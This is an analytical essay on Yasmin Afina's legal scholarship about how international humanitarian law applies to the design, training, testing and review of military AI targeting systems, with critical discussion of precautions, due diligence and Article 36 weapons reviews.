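# Yasmin Afina on international law and military AI

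## Afina's work and the rules of war it applies

Yasmin Afina is a legal scholar who studies military uses of artificial intelligence at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in Geneva. Her field is international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict and is also called the law of armed conflict. She studies what IHL requires of the people who design, train, test and buy military AI systems, often years before a commander uses them in an attack, and argues that the law already requires a good deal of them. Most legal writing on military AI is instead about whether a commander may use a given system in an attack.

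Before joining UNIDIR, Afina led the work on AI policy at Chatham House, a policy institute in London. Her staff profile, UNIDIR's *Yasmin Afina*, also lists law degrees from Essex, Toulouse and the Geneva Academy. HCSS, a think tank in The Hague, names her as an expert of GC REAIM, the global commission on responsible military AI. Nearly all of her legal argument is in *Combat Code Compliance* (2024), the doctoral thesis she began at the University of Essex in 2019. The thesis is dated November 2024, but the university's repository, which received it in July 2025, lists it as Afina (2025). After a chapter on the technology, it covers training data, then design, developers and legal review, and finally uncertainty and error.

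Afina's UNIDIR publications are mostly about policy. *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2026) draws on five regional consultations, all of which she attended. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and Its Implications*, by Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, offers a road map for policy. In 2024, Afina also wrote a draft that preceded UNIDIR's *Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI* (2026).

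Afina had earlier written two short essays for Chatham House. After an algorithm beat a US Air Force pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights, Afina (2020) asked developers to take IHL into account from conception through testing, in *Rage Against the Algorithm*. In *Intelligence is dead*, Afina (2022) warned that talk of "killer robots" makes people overlook surveillance and intelligence software.

### The rules

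Most of the rules Afina applies are in the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (1977), or Additional Protocol I. Some states, including the United States, are not parties to it, but several of its targeting rules still bind them as customary law, which arises from what states consistently do and accept as binding.

Distinction is the rule that attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. A building is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities, and anyone whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. In evidence to the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023), Afina gave the example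 of a US National Security Agency programme that searched mobile phone data, such as locations and call logs, for people who moved about like al-Qaeda couriers. It picked out an Al Jazeera journalist, so a missile strike based on that result would have been an attack on a civilian.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. A lorry full of ammunition outside a crowded block of flats is a lawful target, but if the attacker expects the strike to kill forty residents, the rule almost certainly forbids it. On an empty road the same strike would be lawful. The rule applies to the attacker's judgement before the attack rather than the actual toll, and the treaty gives no scale for weighing lives against advantage. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012), in *Proportionality in Attack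 (Rule 14)*, found that state practice makes this rule customary law in both international and non-international conflicts.

Article 57 requires precautions in attack, which are the steps that put the other rules into effect. A planner with a month-old photograph of an arms depot must, where feasible, check that the building has not since become a shelter. If attacking at night is feasible and would spare the workers next door, the planner must attack at night. CCDCOE's *Principle of precautions*, part of a guide to cyber law from a NATO-accredited centre, treats these duties as binding under both treaty and customary law.

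Article 57's detailed duties fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which does not obviously include an engineer who labels training images. But the article opens with a broader duty to take constant care to spare civilians in all "military operations", a term that CCDCOE reads as covering "any movements, manoeuvres and other activities whatsoever" by armed forces. This broader duty gives Afina's project a stronger basis for applying precautions in the laboratory than the detailed duties do.

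Article 1 of each of the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 sets out the duty to respect and ensure respect. States must obey the Conventions and ensure that others under their authority do too. A government that learns its gunners are shelling ambulances breaks this duty if it does nothing to stop them, even if it never ordered the shelling. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. One treaty, for example, prohibits the use of lasers built to blind people permanently.

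### Beyond autonomous weapons

When Afina started the thesis in 2019, diplomats and scholars were mostly discussing lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which are, roughly, weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention after they are activated. States had been meeting about them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty, but had not agreed on a definition.

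Afina covers all AI that armed forces use in targeting, not just LAWS, partly because she regards the definition of LAWS as a political choice. China, for instance, told other states that it wanted a ban, but it defined LAWS as *fully* autonomous lethal weapons. Afina thinks armed forces are very unlikely to build such weapons, so a ban on those terms would restrain almost nobody and leave little room to discuss how the law applies to less autonomous systems. She also takes the broader view because a program that picks fighters out of intelligence data, like the one used to search for al-Qaeda couriers, can determine whom a missile hits without being part of any weapon.

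Afina, then a research associate at Chatham House, made this point to the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee on 30 March 2023. The committee, two sessions into taking evidence, heard her together with Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and Charles Ovink of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. The opening question was about autonomous weapons, and Afina replied that the committee should look beyond autonomy to AI, and beyond weapons to the software behind strategic decisions and intelligence collection. When Lord Browne of Ladyton later asked about "lethality-enabling" systems, she said the committee should definitely cover them and told the story of the journalist.

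Boulanin agreed that the wider uses mattered but kept to autonomous weapons, arguing that their benefits and risks all stem from the machine doing at least part of the targeting. Lord Grocott, tired of definitions, asked for an example of an existing weapon. Boulanin named the Phalanx, which defends ships against incoming missiles, and the Harpy, a drone that circles until it detects a radar and then destroys it. Afina could not name an autonomous weapon and instead cited reports from Ukraine that Clearview's face recognition was being used to identify the dead and Palantir's software to help select targets.

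Her examples were less clear-cut, but the debate has since moved towards them. SIPRI dates the change from 2023 and links policymakers' interest in decision-support systems to their reported use in Gaza and Ukraine. These systems are software that informs targeting decisions but does not itself apply force. In 2025, the UN General Assembly agreed to convene informal exchanges on military AI (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*). The first took place on 15–17 June 2026, according to *Human Rights in the Shadow of Military Exceptionalism* (Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta, 2026).

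The wide scope still leaves open who counts as a target. Afina writes of "targetable fighters", meaning combatants in wars between states and, in other armed conflicts, civilians who have lost their protection by taking a direct part in hostilities. There is disagreement over when civilians lose that protection. The International Committee of the Red Cross asks whether a person has a continuous combat function, while some states look at membership of an armed group. Afina leaves the choice to the organisations concerned. This is a gap in a study of design, because somebody has to choose a criterion before anyone can train software to recognise the people who meet it. It might not matter much in a study of how armies use AI.

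### The case for acting before deployment

Afina also limits the thesis to the stages before deployment: conception, design, development, testing and evaluation. She describes this as an anticipatory approach to legal compliance. She recommends compliance by design, or building legal requirements into a system from its conception instead of checking for them at the end.

Part of Afina's argument is practical. She assumes that armed forces will acquire these systems, and argues that a state that knows what the law requires of the systems can set criteria for its suppliers. A supplier that knows its client's legal obligations has a commercial reason to build something that will pass the tests. She drew on the example of civilian AI, where governments and companies were already proposing to assess the risks of powerful models before release around the time of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley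 Park.

Afina considered building the thesis around reliability, a word that several state representatives had favoured at a workshop in Stockholm in January 2024. She decided against it because the word means too many things. Some engineers treat a machine as either working or broken, and others allow for states in between. A commander may use the word to mean that the mission succeeds, while a lawyer may use it to mean minimum compliance with the law, which sometimes hinders the mission.

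Article 36 covers "study, development, acquisition or adoption", so for parties to Additional Protocol I at least one duty plainly begins before deployment, although its status as customary law is disputed. Afina's case is less firm on the duty to respect and ensure respect, which does not specify a stage. She argues that if a system cannot comply with the law in battle unless its makers take certain early steps, the duty supports taking those steps. That seems right, but for each measure she needs to show that lawful use would be impossible without it, not just that it would be good practice.

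In 2019, states' experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopted by consensus the principle that international humanitarian law applies fully to all weapons systems, including the "potential development and use" of autonomous ones. Afina takes this as a sign that the law constrains development as well as use. The principle doesn't give engineers practical guidance for their daily work, which Afina tries to supply.

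The week Afina spoke to the Lords, Elon Musk and others had called for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI models. Afina thought six months was far too short, but she saw value in "slow AI", which would leave time for thorough testing. The chair, Lord Lisvane, called this "pie in the sky", saying that the companies putting huge resources into AI have no interest in delay. Afina answered that they do have an interest in avoiding criminal liability and damage to their reputations, and that they could also be regulated. Boulanin thought the military was already slow in this sense, because a state has to put such systems through legal review before adopting them.

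Ovink raised the problem of testing, which looks like the harder one. He saw no clearly proven method for testing systems that may behave differently when the same test is repeated, and test conditions differ from those in battle. If so, developers could build in every legal requirement and still not know whether the system would meet them all in the field. Afina nevertheless made compliance by design her one recommendation to the UK government, adding that the stages after deployment matter too.

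### What the thesis leaves out

Afina sets out to describe the law as it is rather than as it should be. She took a similar line with the Lords when Lord Browne asked whether IHL was sufficient. She replied that its rules are general enough to cover even futuristic warfare, though they need clarifying, and that calling them insufficient would imply gaps for people to exploit. That last point is a reason to avoid saying that the law has gaps, but it doesn't show whether the law has any.

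The thesis also sets aside arguments based on humanity. Many campaigners for a ban argue that letting a machine decide to kill someone violates human dignity. Some rely on the Martens Clause in Article 1 of Additional Protocol I. Where no treaty covers a case, the clause keeps civilians and combatants protected by custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice called the clause an effective means of dealing with rapid changes in military technology.

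Afina finds some of the arguments for human control compelling, but she leaves them out because much of that debate concerns use rather than development. This is not a very good reason, because by her own account, supporters of a ban have invoked the Martens Clause against developing programs that decide whether to use lethal force on a person. In one chapter, she asks whether IHL permits the development of machine learning for targeting people. If she answers yes without considering the clause, that answer is provisional.

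She also assumes that the development and testing of these systems will never be fully autonomous, and that human commanders will keep a role in their deployment and use. She bases the second assumption on an apparent consensus among states in favour of some form of human control. She therefore treats humanity in the thesis mainly as a design problem of how to build systems that allow a person's judgement to be effective. She does not respond to the view that the systems should not exist at all.

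### Method

Afina based her thesis mainly on treaties, cases, legal scholarship, government policy documents, think-tank reports and technical literature. Over five and a half years, she also talked informally with military officers, legal advisers, technologists, company representatives and diplomats. She attended policy meetings as well, including the 2023 and 2024 summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM).

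Consultation is a good way to find out which legal questions trouble practitioners. It also helps to explain published government positions, which often come without a public record of how officials reached them. It is much less useful for establishing what armed forces do. The evidence is what participants said in conversation, and some meetings took place under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Readers cannot check Afina's report that one state at war was worried about its adversary's AI, or her account of what officials favoured in Stockholm.

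Afina takes her examples of military systems from public reports, and her method did not include testing such systems. This limitation matters most for customary law, which depends on state practice, because much of that practice is not public. Boulanin told the Lords, for example, that most states do not disclose the results of their weapons reviews.

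## Building a system: training data, developers and state responsibility

Engineers build most targeting software with machine learning. To teach a program to recognise a tank, they show it many images that people have labelled, rather than writing rules for it to follow. The program adjusts itself until its answers match the labels. Project Maven, a US programme for finding objects in drone footage, reportedly needed more than 100,000 hand-labelled images for each kind of object. If the labels are wrong, or the images come from a place unlike the one where the program will be used, the program learns to misidentify objects.

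In *Bytes and Battles* (2024), a paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI, Afina and Sarah Grand-Clément of UNIDIR complained that talks on military AI had hardly touched on data, while the UN's main initiatives on data governance did not focus on military uses. Afina argues in her thesis that IHL already imposes duties concerning data for military AI.

### Precautions in data

Afina's argument starts from Article 57, which binds those who plan or decide on an attack. They increasingly rely on software to identify and locate people and objects, and the software's output depends largely on its training data. Afina therefore concludes that taking feasible care in an attack must include taking care over the data.

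Suppose a planner asks a program to mark the arms depots in a town. If the program's developers used ten-year-old records, it may mark a building that has since become a clinic. The planner sees only a mark on a map and may not be able to tell how old the records were. The people who assembled the data could most easily have prevented the mistake.

The conclusion is the weak part of Afina's argument. A contractor who labels photographs in peacetime is not obviously planning an attack, or even taking part in the "military operations" covered by the broader duty of constant care. Afina relies on the 1987 Red Cross commentary, which extends that term to whatever armed forces do "with a view to combat". That might include a military laboratory building a targeting program, but a contractor's employees are not members of the armed forces.

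Another of her reasons is that Article 57 covers planning and the choice of weapons, so it applies before anyone fires. She also argues that if commanders must take precautions and their judgement depends on a program, "by extension" its developers must train and test it with those precautions in mind.

The timing of the breach matters. If a state breaches Article 57 by accepting bad training data, it does so even if it never uses the system, which is an implausible reading of a rule about precautions in attack. A more defensible view is that the breach occurs when a commander attacks in reliance on the program's output. But what is feasible depends on the circumstances at the time, and a commander in the middle of a battle cannot retrain a program. The commander may do everything feasible that day even though the real failure happened three years earlier. To cover such cases, Afina needs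 the duty to apply during development, but that need is not evidence that the treaty extends the duty that far.

Afina's 2025 report for UNIDIR, *Regional Perspectives on the Application of International Humanitarian Law*, divides the rules differently. She puts the precautions of Article 57 in the phase "during an attack", which includes planning. Design, testing and procurement come earlier, under weapons review and the duty to respect and ensure respect for the law. She used this division to organise discussions with officials and scholars, so she was not retracting her earlier argument, but the division avoids that argument's weak step.

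The duty to ensure respect seems the better basis for work in peacetime, because states accept it "in all circumstances". Many participants in those discussions thought it could cover even the conception and design of an autonomous weapon. But the duty is vague, and states largely have to work out for themselves what it requires. Article 57 can help them do this. For example, a state that must ensure respect for its rule on verifying targets has a reason not to buy a program that makes verification harder.

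Bruun and Bo (2025), two SIPRI researchers, reach a similar conclusion about biased data in *'Constant care' must be taken to address bias in military AI*. They argue that the duty of constant care "may" make measures against bias a legal requirement rather than just good practice. They describe constant care as a duty on parties to a conflict, so they don't settle the peacetime question either.

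### What "feasible" demands of a buyer

Many states take "feasible" to mean what is practically possible in the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations. In Afina's view, a state that buys a targeting system must therefore make its developers clean the data by finding errors and correcting or removing them. The developers must then keep the data accurate and relevant for as long as the system is in use, which CIGI calls data hygiene, because a map that was correct at delivery can be wrong a year later.

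These checks are slow and expensive, and a supplier will be tempted to skimp on them. Afina thinks the buying state may break the rule on precautions if somebody deliberately leaves out feasible checks. The duty remains the state's, but it affects the supplier through the contract.

Afina does not require perfect data, because some wartime data do not exist and some of the data that do exist cannot be verified. A state that has done everything reasonably within its power, including making demands of its contractors, is not necessarily in breach if an error gets through. She sets no minimum level of accuracy, so a procurement officer has no figure to put in a contract. But a single figure would make little sense, because analysts who check every result can tolerate errors from a photo-sorting program that would be unacceptable in a weapon.

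Afina lists more practical suggestions from participants in UNIDIR's discussions. States could write IHL requirements into calls for tender, divide responsibilities in the contract, turn legal rules into test metrics and run acceptance tests locally. Local tests matter most to smaller states, which can often afford only finished products. These states have no say over the training data, so their main precaution is testing before deployment, alongside legal review.

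### Old maps and disputed labels

In July 2022, Ukraine's security service reported that Russian commanders had invaded with maps from 1969, which left out housing and reservoirs built around Kharkiv in the 1970s. Afina accepts that if the Russians had unknowingly shelled the new housing, the civilian deaths might have been accidental. She argues that there could still be a case against them under the rule on precautions, because they had the means to get newer maps. The claim about the maps comes from one side in the war, and the civilian deaths in her example are hypothetical. The case is also easy under Article 57 because no AI was involved and the people with the bad maps were planning the attacks themselves. If a developer had put the same maps into a training set, the argument would again depend on the weak step.

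In May 2021, Israel destroyed a tower in Gaza that housed Associated Press and Al Jazeera offices. Israel said that Hamas military intelligence was operating there. The journalists said they had worked in the building for years and seen no sign of it, and Israel did not publish the evidence that the United States and others asked for. Afina asks what would happen if Israel used its record of the strike to train a decision-support system. Unless the record also included the doubts, the system would learn the official justification and apply it to similar buildings.

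Afina does not claim that Israel has done this. But the example shows a limit to data cleaning, which works only when somebody knows the right answer. Here the label "military objective" is itself in dispute, and the armed force that carried out the strike would probably choose it. A sensible precaution would be to leave disputed strikes out of the training data, or to have lawyers outside the chain of command label them. Afina asks who should do the labelling but does not answer the question.

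### Unrepresentative data

A system trained on accurate data can still make mistakes if the data come from the wrong population. Afina gives the example of herders who carry guns to protect their livestock. They are civilians, but a system trained where only fighters carry rifles might classify them as targets. In the thesis, she makes the same point about wedding guests who fire into the air in parts of Yemen and Saudi Arabia, and about soldiers who surrender with local words or gestures that the developers never recorded.

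Collecting more data does not reliably reduce bias. Afina cites Abeba Birhane and colleagues, who tested fourteen models that match images with text. They found that with more training data, the probability of labelling someone as a criminal rose by 65% for Black men and 69% for Latino men. These were not military systems, but the finding is a good reason to distrust a supplier whose only remedy for bias is a bigger dataset.

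*Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, the longer SIPRI report behind Bruun and Bo's article, describes two ways in which bias can kill civilians. A system may mistake them for targets, as with the herders, or fail to notice them at all. If the training images included nobody in a wheelchair, a program that counts people near a target may miss wheelchair users, and the commander will then underestimate the harm when judging proportionality. Bruun and Bo drew on five interviews and a workshop with fifteen experts. Their cases are hypothetical, so they show how harm could happen but not how often it does.

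Bruun and Bo warn that collecting more representative data to fit a system to a local population may mean more surveillance of that population. Afina says that armed forces must respect the right to privacy when they collect data, but she does not say how much accuracy they should give up to protect it.

### Proxy data

Often nobody can directly observe the fact that matters. Members of armed groups rarely wear uniforms, so analysts infer membership from proxies, or indirect signs, such as the phone locations and call logs used in the programme that picked out the Al Jazeera journalist.

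Human Rights Watch has argued that fully autonomous weapons could not tell fighters from civilians when the fighters wear no uniforms or other markings, partly because machines cannot judge intentions. Afina replies that people also rely on indirect evidence, and that IHL does not make status depend on a uniform alone. For example, a uniformed soldier who has surrendered is protected. She concludes that using such proxies is not unlawful in itself and that a system should be judged by whether it can comply with the law.

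That is persuasive, but it does little to show whether a particular proxy is good enough. A supplier could truthfully advertise a program as more than 99% accurate even if most of the people it flags are flagged by mistake. Suppose there are 100 couriers among a million phone users, and the program flags 99% of the couriers and one in a thousand of everyone else. It will flag 99 couriers and about 1,000 other people, so about nine in ten of those flagged will not be couriers.

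Afina also suggests that precautions may sometimes require proxies. Researchers have used stickers to make a neural network read a stop sign as a speed limit sign, and an enemy might similarly disguise the red cross on a hospital. A program that also took account of vehicles rushing in and out might still recognise the hospital. But she concedes that heavy traffic could also mean a busy military post, and that an enemy could surround a command centre with signs of civilian life. Her argument supports using several kinds of evidence, but developers would still have to test whether each proxy helps.

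Afina gives a weak example when she offers poverty as the kind of indicator that could help establish someone's status. She reports hearing at a 2024 consultation in Santiago that Latin American states generally think poor people are more likely to belong to armed groups. Poverty is no evidence that a particular person is taking part in hostilities, and a program that used it would put poor civilians at greater risk. Bruun and Bo describe a similar problem with prepaid phone cards, which a developer might associate with fighters although many migrant workers use them.

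People made this kind of mistake long before machine learning. In February 1991, US aircraft bombed the Amiriyah air-raid shelter in Baghdad and killed civilians inside. The United States had taken it for a command centre, citing intercepted communications and images of military vehicles. The building also had barbed wire and protection against electromagnetic pulses. Yet signs in Arabic and English marked it as a shelter, and a nursery school, a supermarket and a mosque stood nearby. Afina argues that the rule on precautions forbade relying on proxies alone. She also says the United States should have demonstrated certainty, which is more than Article 57 requires and more than she asks of training data.

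### Positive identification

Afina concludes that if software recognises targets by features it has found for itself, its developers must limit it to the positive identification of lawful targets. The program should treat every person and object as protected unless it finds, with the highest attainable confidence, that they meet the criteria for a target.

This follows the structure of Additional Protocol I, which sets criteria for combatants and military objectives. It treats everybody and everything else as civilian, including people whose status is in doubt. Software needs a default classification for when its evidence is inconclusive, and Afina is surely right that the default should not be "target".

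A high threshold makes the program miss more real targets. Afina accepts this because a missed target usually leads to no attack, while a false identification can kill someone the law protects. But "highest attainable confidence" is her phrase, whereas Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. A state could argue that a lower threshold meets that requirement if analysts check each result.

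Afina adds that developers with limited resources could concentrate their testing on the features of targets, since the program treats everything else as protected. This seems a mistake. A wounded or surrendering soldier may match every feature of a combatant, so the program also has to recognise surrender, as she insists elsewhere in the thesis. The presumption also doesn't help with the people in wheelchairs, because a program can identify a target correctly and still not warn the commander about the civilians beside it. Developers therefore have to test how well it detects people who are not targets.

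Even a well-built system will produce some false positives, and Afina does not think every one is unlawful. In 1999, NATO aircraft hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake and killed three people. The prosecutor at the Yugoslavia tribunal declined to open an investigation because the aircrew and senior leaders involved had received wrong information. Afina expects similar reasoning to protect people who rely on a system's false positive, provided they took feasible steps to check it.

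### Who is "the developer"?

Many people build a military AI system, although diplomats often speak of "the developer" as if one person did. Afina lists people who collect and label data, write code, train the model and test it. Some work for the armed forces and others for contractors. Some may not know that they are involved, because military projects use free software that anyone can contribute to. Project Maven, for instance, used Google's TensorFlow library. Charles Ovink told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that engineers often see only their own part of a project, and that fairly junior employees can affect military systems when they choose data or adjust parameters.

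Human Rights Watch and others fear that when so many people are involved, nobody will be accountable. Afina's main answer is state responsibility. Under the International Law Commission's articles on the subject, the conduct of state organs and of bodies exercising governmental authority counts as the conduct of the state. She applies this to military research agencies such as DARPA in the United States and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory in Britain. If such an agency buys a surveillance drone without properly testing whether its forces can use it lawfully, that failure is attributed to the state.

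An ordinary software company does not become part of the state by selling to an army. Afina told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that public international law is "fundamentally made by and for states". In the United States, she said, self-regulation left companies "marking their own homework". She agreed with Lord Lisvane that individual governments could regulate them. She mentioned the US Food and Drug Administration as one model, saying that it releases products in phases and audits them afterwards.

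People can commit war crimes regardless of who employs them, but a conviction generally requires a guilty state of mind. Afina accepts that this state of mind would be hard to prove for a programmer who never meant to build a targeting system, and says that the commander remains responsible for the system's use in battle. She also claims that individual responsibility can be upheld in virtually all circumstances. These positions are hard to reconcile, because there may be no one to convict if the commander reasonably trusted the program and its programmers meant no harm.

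She replies that weak enforcement is a problem throughout international law. She cites the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who argues that no international mechanism provides accountability for most unintended civilian harm in war. If Crootof is right, the gap remains for AI but is not unique to it.

### Due diligence

Afina uses due diligence to connect companies' conduct with the state's obligations. Due diligence is a standard for judging whether a state did what it reasonably could to prevent, halt or redress harm. It always applies to an existing obligation, such as the duty to ensure respect or the duty to take precautions, because it is not a separate rule. A state may be responsible if it knew, or should have known, of harmful conduct on its territory and did not take reasonable steps against it. Afina infers that states must supervise their own arms and software industries, and that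 a state buying from abroad must build safeguards into the purchase.

She applies the standard to bias. States could not meet a duty to remove all bias, but they can pay for audits and for testers who try to make the system fail, and they can repeat the tests for each new theatre of war. They can also reward outsiders who find bias in unclassified code. Bruun and Bo agree that nobody can eliminate bias, but they emphasise restricting use more. If operators cannot check an autonomous weapon's choices after activation, Bruun and Bo would limit it to tasks that do not depend on judging human behaviour, such as attacking clearly identifiable military objects in areas without civilians. This addition is important because a state may do all the testing Afina recommends and still find the system biased.

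Others doubt that supervision under existing law is enough. *Corporate data enablers* argues that companies supplying armed forces with data and analysis face minimal accountability under international law when the resulting systems cause harm. It proposes that states regulate these companies, make special agreements with them and examine data governance in weapons reviews.

The legal scholar Marco Longobardo has objected that due diligence does not suit prohibitions. In his view, a state that attacks civilians breaches the ban on doing so, however hard it tried to comply. Afina answers that states can take active steps to avoid a prohibited result, such as choosing precise weapons in a crowded city. She cites the International Court of Justice's 2007 judgment in *Bosnia v Serbia*, which held that states must use "all means reasonably available to them" to prevent genocide, but need not succeed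 in every circumstance.

The judgment supports Afina's argument less than she suggests. The court was applying the duty to prevent genocide, which, as Afina notes, is distinct from the prohibition on committing it, so Longobardo could accept the whole passage. Due diligence fits the duties to take precautions and ensure respect, which already require effort, and most of Afina's proposals need nothing more.

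Afina warns of "compliance-washing", in which a state points to its careful procedures to excuse breaking a strict prohibition. A government that deliberately attacked civilians could not defend itself by producing its bias audits. She adds that even a state acting in good faith may reduce the risk of error through due diligence and still have a system it cannot lawfully use.

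## Reviewing a system: Article 36, software and the law on cyber operations

Due diligence cannot guarantee that a state will be able to use a system lawfully. A legal review under Article 36 is meant to reveal any problem before anyone uses the system in combat.

A weapon is unlawful by nature if its normal use would always break the law, for instance because it inevitably causes unnecessary suffering or cannot be aimed at a military target. Most weapons pass this test, and reviewers must then work out which uses would be unlawful. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a driverless vehicle with a machine gun. In tests, it distinguishes soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. Reviewers could approve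 it and give commanders a checklist of the conditions in which they may use it.

Reviewers assess a weapon's normal or expected use, as CCDCOE's *Legal review of cyber weapons, means and methods of warfare* explains. A rifle is not unlawful merely because a soldier could shoot a prisoner with it. Machine learning makes normal use harder to predict. A neural network may do well in tests even though its developers cannot explain why, and Buchan warns that its compliance may then be "more luck than judgement". He suggests placing strict conditions on these systems, such as defensive use only, and banning their deployment if no conditions are adequate.

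### Which states must review

More than 170 states are parties to Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 binds them. Lawyers disagree about whether custom imposes the same duty on other states. Buchan cites the treaty's wide membership and a similar duty in the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 in support of the view that it does. A 2016 textbook quoted by CCDCOE also says that non-parties have an implied obligation, though not necessarily in the same terms.

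The evidence against a customary duty to review weapons seems stronger. Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to review new weapons. Among non-parties, whose behaviour matters most here, only the United States and Israel are known to do so. The United States conducts reviews as a matter of policy and has said it does not regard Article 36 as customary law. Israel praises reviews but does not call them a customary duty.

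According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), non-parties may still have to review weapons under every state's duty to respect and ensure respect for IHL. Buchan agrees, but he thinks this duty is narrower than Article 36 because it requires a review before a weapon reaches the battlefield, and only for compliance with IHL. Article 36 applies from the moment a state begins to study a weapon and covers every rule of international law that binds the state, including human rights law.

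Many states would struggle to do either kind of review. At UNIDIR's consultations, Afina found that a handful of states had the staff and procedures, while a significant number worried about money and technical expertise. A state that buys a finished product must still do its own review and cannot rely on the seller's or another government's.

### Machine learning for targeting people

The ICRC wants to rule out the use of autonomous weapons against people. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 180 organisations, wants to ban all systems that use sensors to target people. In her thesis, Afina asks whether existing IHL supports a ban on developing machine learning for this purpose. She concludes that it does not, with two narrow exceptions.

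Afina focuses on the assumptions developers make when they choose which features indicate a fighter. Some are dangerous. A program that treats men of military age as more likely targets would, she notes, resemble the profiling by Bosnian Serb forces at Srebrenica. Others protect people, such as the assumption that anyone lying flat on the ground is out of the fight. She adds, as she did about proxies, that people rely on such assumptions too. Programs that target buildings also need assumptions about which ones are military objectives.

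This is a good answer to the claim that assumptions make every such system unlawful, but not to the narrower claim that no available system makes good enough assumptions about people. A tank usually remains a lawful target in the seconds before a strike, but a soldier may surrender in that time. Testing is needed to establish whether software can reliably recognise surrender, and the results may differ between systems.

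Afina's exceptions are weapons that by their nature cause unnecessary suffering, and systems designed specifically to kill civilians or fighters who are wounded, sick or surrendering. She thinks a treaty banning the development of either would be legally justified. But these exceptions would restrain very little. The rule on unnecessary suffering concerns the injury, and a bullet causes the same injury whether a person or a program chose the target. Killing prisoners is already a war crime, and Afina questions whether any state wants a machine built for it.

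Afina reports that officials and scholars at the UNIDIR consultations disagreed about whether autonomous weapons are unlawful by nature. Some thought they were, and often added a moral objection to letting machines kill. Others thought legality depended too much on context to judge these weapons as a class. A third group wanted a treaty to reaffirm the existing bans on weapons that are indiscriminate or cause unnecessary suffering, but accepted that some autonomous weapons might be lawful and might even help armies comply with IHL.

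They also disagreed about whether it matters that the target is a person. Some thought the risk of attacking the wrong people was too high, either because the technology was inadequate or because the rule on precautions made such use hard to justify. Others, like Afina in the thesis, saw broadly the same legal issues as with targeting equipment. A ban limited to people would also need a rule for attacks on objects with people inside, such as a crewed tank.

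Afina left the Martens Clause out of her analysis, although campaigners rely on it. Buchan thinks reviewers do not have to test weapons against the clause's "principles of humanity" as a separate standard, because state practice does not support that reading. He treats the clause as an aid to interpreting other rules. Two judges of the International Court of Justice took the opposite view in dissenting opinions in 1996. If Buchan is right, the omission barely weakens Afina's conclusion.

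### Software that only informs targeting

Article 36 covers a new "weapon, means or method of warfare". A missile is a weapon, but a program that adds names to a list of suggested targets may not be. Afina compares AI with fire, which is used in some weapons and also in kitchen hobs. States dealt with fire in a protocol that defines incendiary weapons as weapons designed to set fire to objects or burn people. A similar definition might cover an autonomous weapon, but it would leave out an intelligence program, which does nothing directly to the target.

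Afina also doesn't think that the terms "means" and "methods" cover the program. The ICRC describes means of warfare as the physical things used to inflict damage, while methods are generally the ways weapons are used. Under these definitions, a state could leave the program out of its Article 36 reviews even if the program's suggestions led to someone's death.

Afina argues that the state must review it anyway. A commander who uses the program assumes that it is reliable and usually lacks the expertise to check. She concludes that the rule on precautions requires a legal review of any system that feeds into the decision to attack. She also relies on the duty to respect and ensure respect. In her example, a state buying an unarmed surveillance drone must verify that the drone's development and use would minimise the risk of violations.

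The duty to take precautions is a better basis here than it was for training data, because the commander who relies on the program is plainly planning an attack. But Article 57 requires feasible steps to verify the target, and a formal review of the software is only one possible step. An army could reply that its analysts check every name against independent sources, which would be a fair answer if they had the time and sources to do so, but not if they approved names in seconds. The duty to ensure respect again seems the stronger basis, because it applies while the state can still refuse to buy the program.

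Afina also wants reviewers to check whether such software is unlawful by nature, and cites the ban on unnecessary suffering. This makes little sense for a program that injures nobody. The valuable part of her proposal is having lawyers identify the software's lawful uses and the safeguards it needs.

Buchan thinks Article 36 already covers much of this software. He uses a broader definition of means of warfare, which includes equipment that is not a weapon but has "a direct impact on the offensive capability" of a force. He applies this definition to three systems that Israel has reportedly used in Gaza. Lavender marks people as suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, Gospel marks buildings, and Where's Daddy? tracks people to their homes. Israel's armed forces have described their systems as tools that help analysts cross-reference information. Buchan considers all three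 to be means of warfare, even though people make the final decisions, but he excludes software that only maps terrain or helps a ship navigate.

Afina and Buchan therefore agree that a state should review a program like Lavender, but they disagree about why. For parties to Additional Protocol I, Buchan's reading seems better. The Netherlands and Switzerland say that a review of a missile system must consider its built-in targeting sensor, and it would be odd to examine that sensor but ignore the program that chose the missile's target. But Israel is not a party, so Article 36 does not oblige it to review Lavender, whatever the definition of "means". Any obligation would have to come from the rules Afina relies on, and Buchan accepts one of them, the duty to ensure respect.

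### When to review again

Afina told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that a system that has passed an Article 36 review may not always comply with the law, because the system may change. Her main example in the thesis is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its own actions and may go on learning after deployment. She doubts that armed forces are keen to use such programs for targeting. But suppliers also update ordinary programs, so the problem is not limited to reinforcement learning.

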